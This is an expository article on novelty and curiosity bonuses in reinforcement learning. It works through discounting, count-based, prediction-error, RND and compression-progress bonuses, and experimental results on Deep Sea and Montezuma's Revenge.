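# Rewarding novelty and creativity: does it make learning agents give up immediate payoff for long-term exploration?

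## What does it mean for an agent to put later reward before immediate reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and write text. Usually the reward measures success at a task. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also worked with a second kind of reward, given for novelty, such as reaching a state the agent has seldom visited or observing something it failed to predict. They use it because an agent that only repeats whatever has brought reward so far may never find anything better, and in some environments it never finds any reward at all.

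An agent that learns from such a mixture will sometimes pass up an available reward to go somewhere unfamiliar. This may be long-term thinking, but the reward for novelty also arrives immediately, so the agent may just be taking the larger of two immediate rewards. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

### Reward over time

At each step the agent is in a state (its position in a maze, for instance, or the picture on a game screen), takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. The reward for what the designer wants done is the task reward; papers usually call it extrinsic reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard aim, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later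 rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast a reward's weight shrinks with delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Murphy calls the agent myopic. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.9 suits an agent with about ten steps left and γ = 0.99 suits one with about a hundred. A high γ makes an agent patient, but it can become too patient to be useful. In a small corridor world that Murphy works through, an agent with γ = 1 collects the same reward whether it heads for the goal now or later, so it has no reason to go now.

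An optimal policy has a return over the whole horizon at least as high as that of every other policy, including those that collect reward early. An agent that follows it loses nothing by that measure, even if it passes up some immediate reward. People often describe far-sighted behaviour as giving up a short-term optimum for a long-term one, which makes little sense if taken literally.

To call a choice a sacrifice, we need to say more precisely which payoff the agent gives up. It could be the best payoff now, meaning the largest reward available at the next step, or the best payoff given what the agent knows, meaning the highest expected return if it learns nothing further. A chess player who gives up her queen for a forced mate gives up the first but not the second, since she already knows the move wins. A diner who leaves a reliable restaurant for an untried one gives up both.

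The diner faces what the field calls the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent exploits when it uses what it already knows to collect reward, and explores when it acts to learn about its environment. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), an agent that mostly exploits learns too little to choose well, but one that mostly explores can miss immediate reward. The survey cites Richard Sutton's 1990 work on mazes that changed over time, in which the agent had to take seemingly inferior actions to learn efficiently, even though these could reduce its short-term reward.

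### Adding a bonus for novelty

The novelty bonus, which papers call intrinsic reward, curiosity or an exploration bonus, usually enters by simple addition:

total reward = r + βb

Here r is the task reward, b is the bonus for that step and β is a weight of zero or more. The bonus might reflect how rarely the agent has visited the state. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a common formulation, with the same γ discounting both r and b. Designers typically tune β by hand and leave it fixed, although the right balance may differ between tasks and between stages of training.

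The agent learns to maximise the sum of the task reward r and a weighted novelty bonus, and the policy that is best for this sum may not be best for r alone. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) notes that this can happen at any nonzero bonus weight. Among the Atari video games it discusses, bonuses help in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where task reward is sparse, but hurt in *James Bond*.

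In some environments, adding a bonus does not change which policies are optimal. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for a task in which the agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence of tokens. Each further correct token adds task reward and never reduces the total bonus, so the two rewards never conflict and the optimal policies are the same at every value of β. (In a variant with sparse reward, the proof also needs a patient agent: for a sequence of k tokens, γ must exceed (k − 1)/k.) Training with a bonus therefore does not by itself show that the bonus made the agent give anything up, because that can happen only when the bonus and the task reward favour different actions.

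### Three causes of the same behaviour

An agent might pass up an immediate reward for three reasons. It may be patient, meaning that γ is high and it knows of a larger reward further off. It may be acting on the value of information, which is the increase in expected future task reward that comes from knowing more. Or it may go somewhere unfamiliar because it is rewarded for novelty itself.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives an example that separates the first two causes. (A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, is a model that counts what the agent has learned so far as part of its state.) A caterpillar hatches on a weed that yields 21 units of reward per step. A nearby bush is empty nine times out of ten and otherwise yields 150 per step. Crawling from one plant to the other takes away 5 units of reward. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed for good is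 worth 420, while going to the bush, tasting it, and then settling on the better plant is worth 600, so the caterpillar should explore. Solving the paper's equation for the break-even point gives a γ of about 0.82, below which the caterpillar is too impatient for exploring to be worthwhile and should stay on the weed.

A patient agent can still fail to explore. Lidayan and colleagues also consider a caterpillar that has the same γ and the correct odds, but ranks its plans as though it would never revise them. It values the plan "go to the bush and stay there" at 280 and staying on the weed at 420, so it stays on the weed and never finds out what the bush holds. The whole gap between 280 and 600 comes from being able to turn back after finding the bush empty, which this caterpillar ignores.

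They claim that many widely used algorithms resemble the second caterpillar. Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action, and policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, both act roughly as if current beliefs were final, because planning that accounts for one's own future learning is usually intractable. A novelty bonus can stand in for the value of information that these algorithms would otherwise leave out, so an agent that pursues the bonus acts much as a better reasoner would without one. This works only as long as the novel things are also the useful ones to know about. Amin and colleagues' taxonomy similarly separates bonus-based methods from what they call deliberate exploration, in which the agent tries to compute or approximate the optimal solution to the trade-off.

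### One door

A simpler example shows all three causes. An agent is in a room that gives 1 unit of task reward per step. It can open a door, which takes one step and earns nothing. With probability 0.1, the door leads to a place that gives 3 units per step from then on. Otherwise, the agent goes back to earning 1 unit per step.

Staying is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ). After opening the door, the agent earns an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 per step, starting one step later, so opening is worth 1.2γ/(1 − γ). Opening is worth more than staying only if 1.2γ exceeds 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.83. If γ is read as the chance of surviving each step, the door is worth opening for an agent with more than six steps left on average.

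| γ | Value of staying | Value of opening | One-time bonus at which opening draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.8 | none needed |
| 0.95 | 20 | 22.8 | none needed |

An agent with γ = 0.9 that knows the odds and plans to react to what it finds will open the door for the information, even without a bonus. If it had to commit beforehand to staying on the far side, and the far side gave no reward in the bad case, the plan's value would be only 0.3γ/(1 − γ), which is lower than the value of staying put for every γ.

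If the door were instead certain to lead to a place with a reward of 1.2 per step, the values of staying and opening would be the same as before, and so would the threshold of 0.83. But the agent would have nothing to find out, so opening the door would show only patience.

The last case restores the gamble and gives the agent γ = 0.8. Staying is worth 5 and opening the door is worth 4.8, so the agent should stay. A one-time bonus of more than 0.2 for opening the door reverses that choice (here and below, the bonus means the weighted amount βb). The agent then loses task reward, as it discounts it. Whether the designer should mind is less clear. The agent gives up 1 unit and then gains 0.2 per step on average, so without discounting it recovers the expected loss five steps after opening the door. For a designer who cares about the next hundred steps, the bonus improves the expected result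 by making a short-sighted agent choose as it would with a higher γ.

A recurring bonus, by contrast, can make the agent give up the task reward for good without waiting for anything. If we replace the door with a side room that gives no task reward but a bonus of 1.1 on every step, staying there is worth 1.1/(1 − γ), compared with 1/(1 − γ) for staying in the room with task reward. The side room is worth more at every γ, as it would be with any bonus above 1, so the agent enters and never leaves. Even a completely myopic agent goes in, because the side room gives the larger reward at each step.

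Most novelty bonuses shrink as a place becomes familiar, so the agent would eventually leave. Lidayan and colleagues built a small example in which the bonus persists. Their agent moves along a row of eight states with the task reward at the far end. Near the start is an action, "watch TV", that moves the agent at random between two neighbouring states, so the outcome stays unpredictable however often the agent tries it. The bonus rewarded errors in predicting the next state. With γ = 0.95 and the bonus weight set at 4 or more, the agent reliably settled on watching TV and earned almost no task reward, even though its γ was well above what the door requires.

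### Three tests

Seeing an agent open the door is not enough to tell why it did so. The γ = 0.9 agent opens it to gain information, the merely patient agent for a certain raise, and the γ = 0.8 agent for a bonus. Murphy notes a general form of this problem in inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour, since infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. To tell the reasons apart, an experimenter has to know or change conditions such as the discount factor, the uncertainty or the bonus. Three tests help interpret the experiments that researchers have run.

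An agent puts later reward before immediate reward only if it forgoes task reward that it could have collected by acting on what it already knew. Where task reward is very sparse, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that has yet to find any has no known reward to give up. Its exploration may be useful, even ingenious, but it is little evidence of whether the agent would leave a room where it can collect reward. A game with small, easy rewards near the start and a large one further away is a much better test.

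**Was it recovered later?** A single run can mislead, so only the average over many runs counts. An agent that opens the door finds nothing nine times out of ten and never gets its unit back, but opening was still the right decision at γ = 0.9. The answer also depends on how reward is measured, since the γ = 0.8 agent with a bonus loses on its own discounted measure but gains on an undiscounted one after five steps. It also depends on which rewards the experimenter counts. If exploration reduces reward during training but improves the final policy, a report of final scores alone will show the gain and omit the loss.

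**Does the behaviour persist when the bonus is removed?** If the agent was only pursuing the bonus, the behaviour should stop, provided the agent is still learning. A frozen policy will keep opening doors because it no longer updates. Even when the agent continues to learn, *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that past bonuses for reaching new areas remain in its estimates of what its actions are worth, so it tends to over-explore and may oscillate between neighbouring states. The agent therefore needs enough further training on task reward alone to correct those estimates. Some designs phase out the bonus during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a bonus weight that can decay over time, and notes that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the optimal one.

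It also matters which behaviour is supposed to persist. Suppose a bonus led an agent through the door, where it found a reward of 3 per step. The agent will stay there after the bonus has gone, because 3 is more than the 1 per step it would get in the first room. The bonus led to a valuable discovery, which may be all the designer wanted, but this does not show that the agent has become more willing to give up immediate reward to explore. To test that, the experimenter has to put the agent back in a room that gives 1 per step, with a door it has not opened and no bonus. Once its estimates have adjusted to having no bonus, the agent with γ = 0.8 will leave that door shut.

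## How is novelty or creativity turned into a reward?

To reward novelty, a program needs some record of what the agent has already encountered and a way to compare new experience with it. Most of the bonuses below differ in what they record. What a bonus records also affects whether it fades as the agent gains experience. A bonus that doesn't fade can permanently distract the agent from its task.

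### Counting visits

The simplest record is a tally. If N is the number of times the agent has visited a state, including the current visit, the usual count bonus is

b = 1/√N

With a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state, the first visit earns 1, the second 0.71, the fourth 0.50 and the hundredth 0.10. The error in an average of N noisy measurements also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimates for that state may still be. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that most theoretical results on exploration depend on this quantity. They cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus capped at a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too soon.

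For example, a myopic agent might be in a familiar room that gives 1 unit of task reward per step, next to an unfamiliar side room that gives none. If β = 3, the weighted bonus on the Nth step in the side room is 3/√N, which falls to 1 on the ninth step. The agent leaves at about that point, after collecting 14.1 units of bonus and giving up 9 units of task reward. With a bonus of 3/N, it would leave after about three steps.

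Counting breaks down when states never recur exactly, as with camera images and most game screens. Bellemare and colleagues' answer is the pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible screen on the basis of those it has seen. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. For a plain tally with n observations in total, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

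N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises its estimated probability from 0.02 to 0.03, its pseudo-count is 1.94 and the screen is still fairly new. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. In the Atari game *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time. It then grew roughly in proportion to the actual number of crossings but stayed well below that number. The bonus in the main experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for an entirely new screen and about 0.05 once N̂ reaches 1.

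In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) estimate visit counts without a density model. Each time the agent visits a state, their program flips a coin, scores it +1 or −1, and trains a neural network to predict the score from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of the flips so far for that state. After N visits, the square of that average is 1/N in expectation. It is exactly 1 after one visit, and 1 or 0 with equal chance after two. Flipping many coins per visit makes the estimate less noisy.

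### Surprise

A second family of bonuses rewards the agent when a prediction fails. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, train a model to predict what will follow each action, and set the bonus to

b = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next state, φ(s′) is a list of numbers summarising it, φ̂(s′) is the model's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale of the reward. The reward is largest where the model is worst at predicting the results of the agent's actions.

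The choice of summary matters. If the model had to predict every pixel, an agent watching leaves in a breeze would earn a bonus indefinitely, because nobody can predict where each leaf will be. Pathak and colleagues therefore train the summary on a different problem, working out from two successive states which action the agent took between them. Leaf movements do not help with that, so nothing in the training pushes the summary to include them. It should keep whatever the agent controls or is affected by.

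This bonus fades where the model can learn the answer, but it can persist where the outcome is random, as it did for Lidayan and colleagues' TV-watching agent. Random network distillation, or RND, tries to avoid this noisy TV problem by changing what the agent's program has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits, and the bonus is the remaining error:

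b = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The output of f has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same input, so randomness in the output cannot keep the error high. The error is small for states like those f̂ has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this by training f̂ on images of handwritten digits, using many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

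RND's bonus fades, but Lobel and colleagues note that the rate is unpredictable because it depends on how the network happens to learn. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists as a serious drawback that the bonus can also fade too early, because the second network eventually becomes good at imitating the first in general. In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) propose a fix similar to the coin flips. They add random noise of variance σ² to the target at each visit and measure how far the prediction is from the noise-free target. For an ideally trained network, the expected squared distance after n visits is σ²/n, so the bonus fades at a known rate. With the noise set to zero, the method reduces to RND.

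### Information gain

A large prediction error may mean that the agent has something to learn, or only that the world is noisy. Information gain counts just the first. The program keeps a probability distribution over the possible rules of the environment, θ, and the bonus is the drop in uncertainty about θ when the agent sees what its action did:

b = H(θ before) − H(θ after)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, measured here in bits. Programs often estimate the expected gain by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose two models both predict that a coin will land heads half the time. The outcome is uncertain by 1 bit, but the models agree, so the expected gain is zero. If one model is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails, their average prediction is still half and half, but a single toss will show which model is right, so the expected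 gain is 1 bit. A bonus based on the uncertainty of the average prediction would be the same in both cases.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that this bonus converges to zero as data accumulate, and that the agent's value estimates converge to those for task reward alone. The proof assumes that the initial distribution does not rule out the true dynamics. It covers only the limit of unlimited data, so it does not bound how much reward the agent gives up while learning. Bellemare and colleagues connect the idea to counting by showing that, for a suitable density model, the information gained from a state is at most 1/N̂. Kolter and Ng's result therefore implies that a bonus proportional to this information gain produces too little exploration to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

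Information gain ignores task reward, so it differs from the value of information. Opening the door with a 0.1 chance of a better room resolves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, whether that room gives 3 units per step or 1.01. The agent gets the same bonus either way, but with γ = 0.9, opening the door is a good decision only in the first case.

### Creativity as compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, extended the idea of rewarding learning into a theory of creativity. In Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, the agent stores everything it has observed and keeps trying to compress it, that is, to encode it in fewer bits. Any regularity it finds helps. The law of gravity, for example, is a short description that saves a great many bits in recording how apples and other objects fall. The agent's reward is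 the number of bits it saves each time its compressor improves:

b = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Here are some invented figures for three recordings, each of which the agent plays three times, learning what it can in between.

| Recording | Bits needed, 1st to 3rd time | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| White noise | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 0 |
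| An unfamiliar tune | 1,000, 600, 580 | 400, 20 |

In classical information theory, the surprise of an observation is the number of bits needed to encode it. A reward for surprise would always rank the noise at least as high as the tune. Under Schmidhuber's rule, the noise is as boring as the silence because neither becomes easier to compress. The tune is rewarding only while the agent is working out its pattern. He calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is getting shorter, so interest is the rate of change of beauty.

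An agent that can act can produce such data itself, by running an experiment or composing a tune, if it expects the result to contain a pattern that it does not yet know but could learn. Schmidhuber argues that scientists and artists both do this, and he calls an unusually large gain in compression a "discovery". Creativity in this sense is relative to the individual agent. The agent earns the full reward for working out a pattern even if every human already knows it, and it earns nothing for making something new to the world unless its own compressor improves as a result.

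Schmidhuber also has to explain why an agent should pursue compression when its designer wants something else. He argues that a learner with unlimited computing power would find out by itself when curiosity helps, but a limited one that seldom receives any reward lacks the resources to do so, so designers should build curiosity in. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks, and acknowledges that this ignores cases where curiosity does harm. It also ignores the time an agent loses from its task while learning useless patterns.

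Measuring progress is also hard in practice. Schmidhuber's first system, in 1990, rewarded prediction error. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvements in the predictor. Pathak and colleagues agreed in 2017 that learning progress might solve the leaves problem, but wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. In 2018, Burda and colleagues wrote that such methods required a lot of computation and were hard to scale.

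### Novelty within one episode

Training usually consists of many episodes, such as separate plays of a game. The records described so far are lifelong, meaning they carry over from one episode to the next, so the agent gets almost no reward for a corridor it has walked a thousand times. An episodic bonus starts each episode with an empty memory, so the agent is rewarded again the first time it walks that corridor.

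In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov and colleagues store observations from the current episode and train a network to judge whether the agent could get from one observation to another in a few steps. The agent earns a bonus when its present observation seems far from everything in the store. E3B, which Henaff and colleagues introduced in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), uses the formula

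b = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s)

where φ(s) is again a summary of the state and the matrix C accumulates the summaries seen earlier in the episode, starting from a small multiple λ of the identity matrix. If every state had its own separate entry in the summary, this would come to 1/(n + λ) after n earlier visits in the episode. With learned summaries, it also shrinks for states that merely resemble earlier ones.

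Neither bonus has to fade over training, because the memory resets before each episode. The agent can't earn much by staying in one place, but it always earns something by reaching places it hasn't yet visited in that episode, so any conflict between the bonuses and the task may never go away.

NovelD (Zhang et al., 2021) combines both kinds of memory. Its bonus is the RND error of the new state minus a fraction α of the previous state's error, with negative results set to zero. The agent receives this bonus only on its first visit to the new state in an episode. With α = 0.5, moving between two familiar states with errors of 0.1 earns 0.05, while moving from one of them to a state with an error of 0.9 earns 0.85. The bonus therefore mainly rewards moving from familiar states to unfamiliar ones, and it shrinks as the RND errors fall.

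### Control and variety

Two further bonuses often appear alongside these, though they reward something other than unfamiliar states. Empowerment measures how much control the agent has over what happens next. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give it as

b = max I(actions ; later state | current state)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that the agent's next few actions convey about the state it ends up in, and the maximum is over ways of choosing those actions. If the agent can reliably reach any of four distinct states, its empowerment is 2 bits. If it is stuck in a cupboard where every action leaves it in the same place, its empowerment is zero. A position with many options keeps them however often the agent returns, so this bonus does not fade with familiarity. An agent that pursues it will seek out such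 positions and stay there.

Skill diversity rewards an agent for having many distinguishable ways of behaving. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), known as DIAYN, Eysenbach and colleagues give the agent a random label z at the start of each episode and train a second network, q, to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The bonus is

b = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With eight equally likely labels, the bonus reaches at most 3 bits, when the network identifies the label with certainty. It rises over training as the eight behaviours grow apart, and then stays high. The agent might learn to run under one label and to roll under another, but once it has eight distinct habits it has no reason to look for a ninth.

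### From bonus to plan

ε-greedy action selection is a much older way to make an agent explore. The agent usually takes the action it rates highest but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one. This works well where reward is frequent, as Aubret and colleagues note, but badly where reward lies at the end of a long sequence of actions, because each random choice is independent of the one before. For example, if an agent in a four-step corridor has two possible actions at each step and so far prefers to stay put, then with ε = 0.1 it moves forward with probability 0.05. It takes four steps forward in a row about once in 160,000 attempts. In a ten-step corridor, it would take all ten in a row roughly once in ten trillion attempts.

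A novelty bonus can produce a directed journey, because the agent learns about it in the same way as it learns about task reward. Lobel and colleagues write the bonus directly into the target towards which Q-learning moves its estimate, Q, of each action's return:

target = r + βb + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

The last term carries value backwards. Suppose that each of the four steps along the corridor costs 0.1 units of task reward, and that entering the room at the end earns a weighted bonus of 3 and ends the trip. Staying put earns nothing, γ is 0.9, and for now the bonus does not fade. When the agent first enters the room, only the estimate for the last step rises, to 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. On the next trip, the third step leads to a place now worth 2.9, so its own estimate becomes 0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 = 2.51. Two more trips bring the second step to 2.16 and the first to 1.84. From then on,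 the agent sets out along the corridor on purpose, although the first three steps bring nothing but costs. (Programs that replay stored experience or update over several steps at once need fewer trips.)

The agent still has to find the room once before its estimates can lead it back there. The corridor helps because it is also new at first. Each unfamiliar cell earns a bonus, and the next one is a single random step away, so the agent works its way outwards. A program can also count actions as well as states. Bellemare and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, MBIE-EB, that adds a bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried a given action in a given state, and then plans with its model of the environment. An action that the agent has rarely tried at the edge of known territory has a large bonus, and planning includes that bonus in the estimated value of the agent's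 current state, even if the agent has never seen what lies beyond the edge.

### How far ahead the agent looks

In the corridor example, the discount factor and how fast the bonus fades both determine how long the agent keeps making the trip. The first step is worth taking as long as γ³ times the bonus exceeds the discounted losses. If the bonus on the nth visit to the room is 3/√n or 3/n, and the agent's estimates stay accurate as it shrinks, the number of worthwhile trips is as follows.

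| γ | Trips with a bonus of 3/√n | Trips with a bonus of 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 54 | 7 |

An agent with γ = 0.3 never sets out, because the bonus, discounted over the length of the corridor, is too small to make the trip worthwhile. With an episodic memory, the room would earn 3 on every trip, and agents with higher γ would keep going back indefinitely. A bonus can also fade too quickly, disappearing before the agent's value estimates at the start reflect it. Burda and colleagues stress that the agent must learn to use these rewards while they last, since they serve as stepping stones to new states nearby. When they ran more copies of the game in parallel, they held the amount of data for training the RND predictor constant so that the bonus would not fade faster.

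The bonus can also have its own discount factor. Because returns are sums, a program can estimate the returns from task reward and from the bonus separately, then add them. Burda and colleagues did this and preferred a factor of 0.999 for task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. With these settings, a task reward 200 steps away keeps 82 per cent of its weight, while a bonus at the same distance keeps only 13 per cent. Raising the bonus's factor to 0.999 as well made the agent perform worse in *Montezuma's Revenge*, though in runs without any task reward the higher factor had led it to more rooms. By contrast, an agent in *When should agents explore?* (2021) used 0.997 for both. An agent with two different factors can be patient about one kind of reward and impatient about the other. For example, it may accept a long series of penalties to reach something novel but ignore a task reward at the same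 distance, or the reverse.

Besides emptying the memory, resets can affect how much risk an agent takes. An episodic return excludes anything after the game ends. Suppose an agent expects 10 more units of bonus if it plays safe, and a risky jump would add 5 but ends the game half the time. Under an episodic return, the jump is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so the agent plays safe. If bonuses from later games also count, and starting again is worth 8, the jump is worth 7.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 11.5, so the agent jumps. For this reason, Burda and colleagues counted bonuses across games, and found that their agents explored more rooms. They kept the task return episodic because otherwise an agent could keep collecting an easy reward near the start and losing on purpose to start again.

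Even so, they concluded that RND handles only what they call local exploration, such as whether to touch or avoid a particular object. It cannot handle decisions that an agent has to coordinate over a long stretch of play.

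## Do agents paid for novelty give up points now for more later?

Most of the games that made novelty bonuses famous have very sparse rewards, so the agent has little to give up. Better evidence comes from a few experiments, most of them small, in which the agent loses points by exploring.

### Deep Sea

The best-known test is Deep Sea, which Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) designed for *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. The agent starts in the top-left corner of an N × N grid. On every step it drops one row and moves one column left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. A chest sits in the bottom-right corner, and only an agent that goes right on every step can open it. Each step right along this diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N, while steps left give 0. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, and its contents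 stay the same in every episode.

Suppose the agent already knows which action moves it right. In the first episode, going for the chest has an expected return of −0.01, compared with 0 for going left, and no discount factor makes the trip worthwhile within that episode. But once the agent knows what the chest holds, it can collect 0.99 in each later episode if it is treasure, or stay away if it is a bomb, for an average of 0.495 per episode. One further episode is enough to make up for the expected loss many times over. The reason to go is therefore the value of the information, not patience within the episode or a reward for novelty.

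Osband and colleagues work out how long different ways of exploring would take. An agent that always follows its best current estimate goes left and never learns. An agent that moves at random opens the chest with probability 1/2^N, or about once in a thousand episodes for N = 10, a million for N = 20 and a quadrillion for N = 50. An agent that values information also fails if it counts only what the next step will reveal. Once it knows how to move right from the first cell, doing so again loses points and teaches it nothing on that step.

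An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise finds the best policy within N episodes. Another agent randomly draws one set of value estimates that fits its experience so far before each episode, and follows it to the end. About half of these draws assume treasure, so this agent takes about 2N episodes. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, meaning that the agent considers what an action will let it learn later as well as what it reveals immediately.

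A later version of the problem, from the diagnostic tests in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), always has treasure in the chest and deducts reward for every step right. The best return is 0.99, and *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) points out that every other sequence of moves returns zero or less. So until the agent finds the treasure, going left everywhere looks best from its experience.

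Osband and colleagues ran three agents on grids from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50, for 10,000 episodes each. DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and A2C (a policy-gradient method) scored badly. Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value estimates in parallel and follows one of them for a whole episode, did well without a novelty bonus.

The practical versions are much slower than the idealised ones. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reports that Bootstrapped DQN with 20 value estimates needed about 5,200 episodes on a 20 × 20 grid, where the idealised agent needs at most about 40. This version adds a fixed random function, called a prior, to each estimate so that the estimates disagree about untried actions. The same paper found that resampling past data without such a prior does not work, because the early data contain no reward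 and so no resample gives the agent a reason to go anywhere new.

An agent that solves Deep Sea does give up task reward now for more later, but exploring loses it at most 0.01 per episode, and the prize is 1. The problem is hard because the agent has to keep accepting small losses for N steps in a row before it learns anything about the prize.

### Adding a bonus to Deep Sea

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, trained A2C on Deep Sea with and without several bonuses, using a bonus weight of 1. The table gives the task return averaged over 100,000 training episodes and five runs, so slow learning lowers this average.

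| Bonus | 10 × 10 | 14 × 14 | 20 × 20 | 24 × 24 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Visit counts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Prediction error | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| RND | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

With visit counts, the agent gave up points to explore and later earned back many times more on grids up to 20 × 20. RND did worse than no bonus on the smallest grid. A return that rounds to −0.01 means that the agent went right on at least half of its steps, on average, and found almost no treasure. Without a bonus, A2C went left on the larger grids and lost nothing. Here the RND bonus made the agent give up points without earning them back.

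Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that RND failed in most of their Deep Sea runs. They attribute this to the bonus being added to the reward, which raises an action's estimated value only after the agent has taken it. Such a bonus can draw the agent back to a new place but cannot attract it to an action it has never tried. On a 50 × 50 grid without treasure, every method quickly reached about 300 of the 1,275 reachable cells, but RND then found new ones very slowly.

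Their own method, VBE, adds the bonus to the value estimates when the agent chooses an action. It trains networks to predict randomly generated value functions and uses the largest prediction error as the bonus. That error starts high for untried actions and also reflects uncertainty about the states an action leads to. VBE visited all 1,275 cells, even with only one of these networks.

### Montezuma's Revenge

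RND became known for its results on a very different problem, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player moves through the rooms of an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding hazards, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. Burda and colleagues trained agents on this and five other Atari games with sparse rewards, using 1.97 billion frames in most experiments. Their baseline was PPO, a policy-gradient method, without a bonus. These were the average scores in 2018.

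| Game | RND | PPO without a bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

Both agents used a discount factor of 0.999 for task reward, so the weight given to later reward does not alone explain the gap in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But raising that factor from 0.99 to 0.999, while leaving the bonus's factor at 0.99, did greatly improve RND's score. Using separate value estimates for task reward and bonus did not help by itself. A single combined estimate did slightly better when both returns were episodic and had the same discount factor.

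For most of the game, the agent gives up little besides time. Agents that Burda and colleagues trained on the bonus alone still found more than half of the rooms on the first level. In the best setting, four out of five runs reached a return of 6,700 at some point. They scored because getting into new rooms requires picking up keys and opening doors, which also earn points. Since the same actions mostly earn both novelty and task reward, a high score is little evidence that the agent will choose one over the other.

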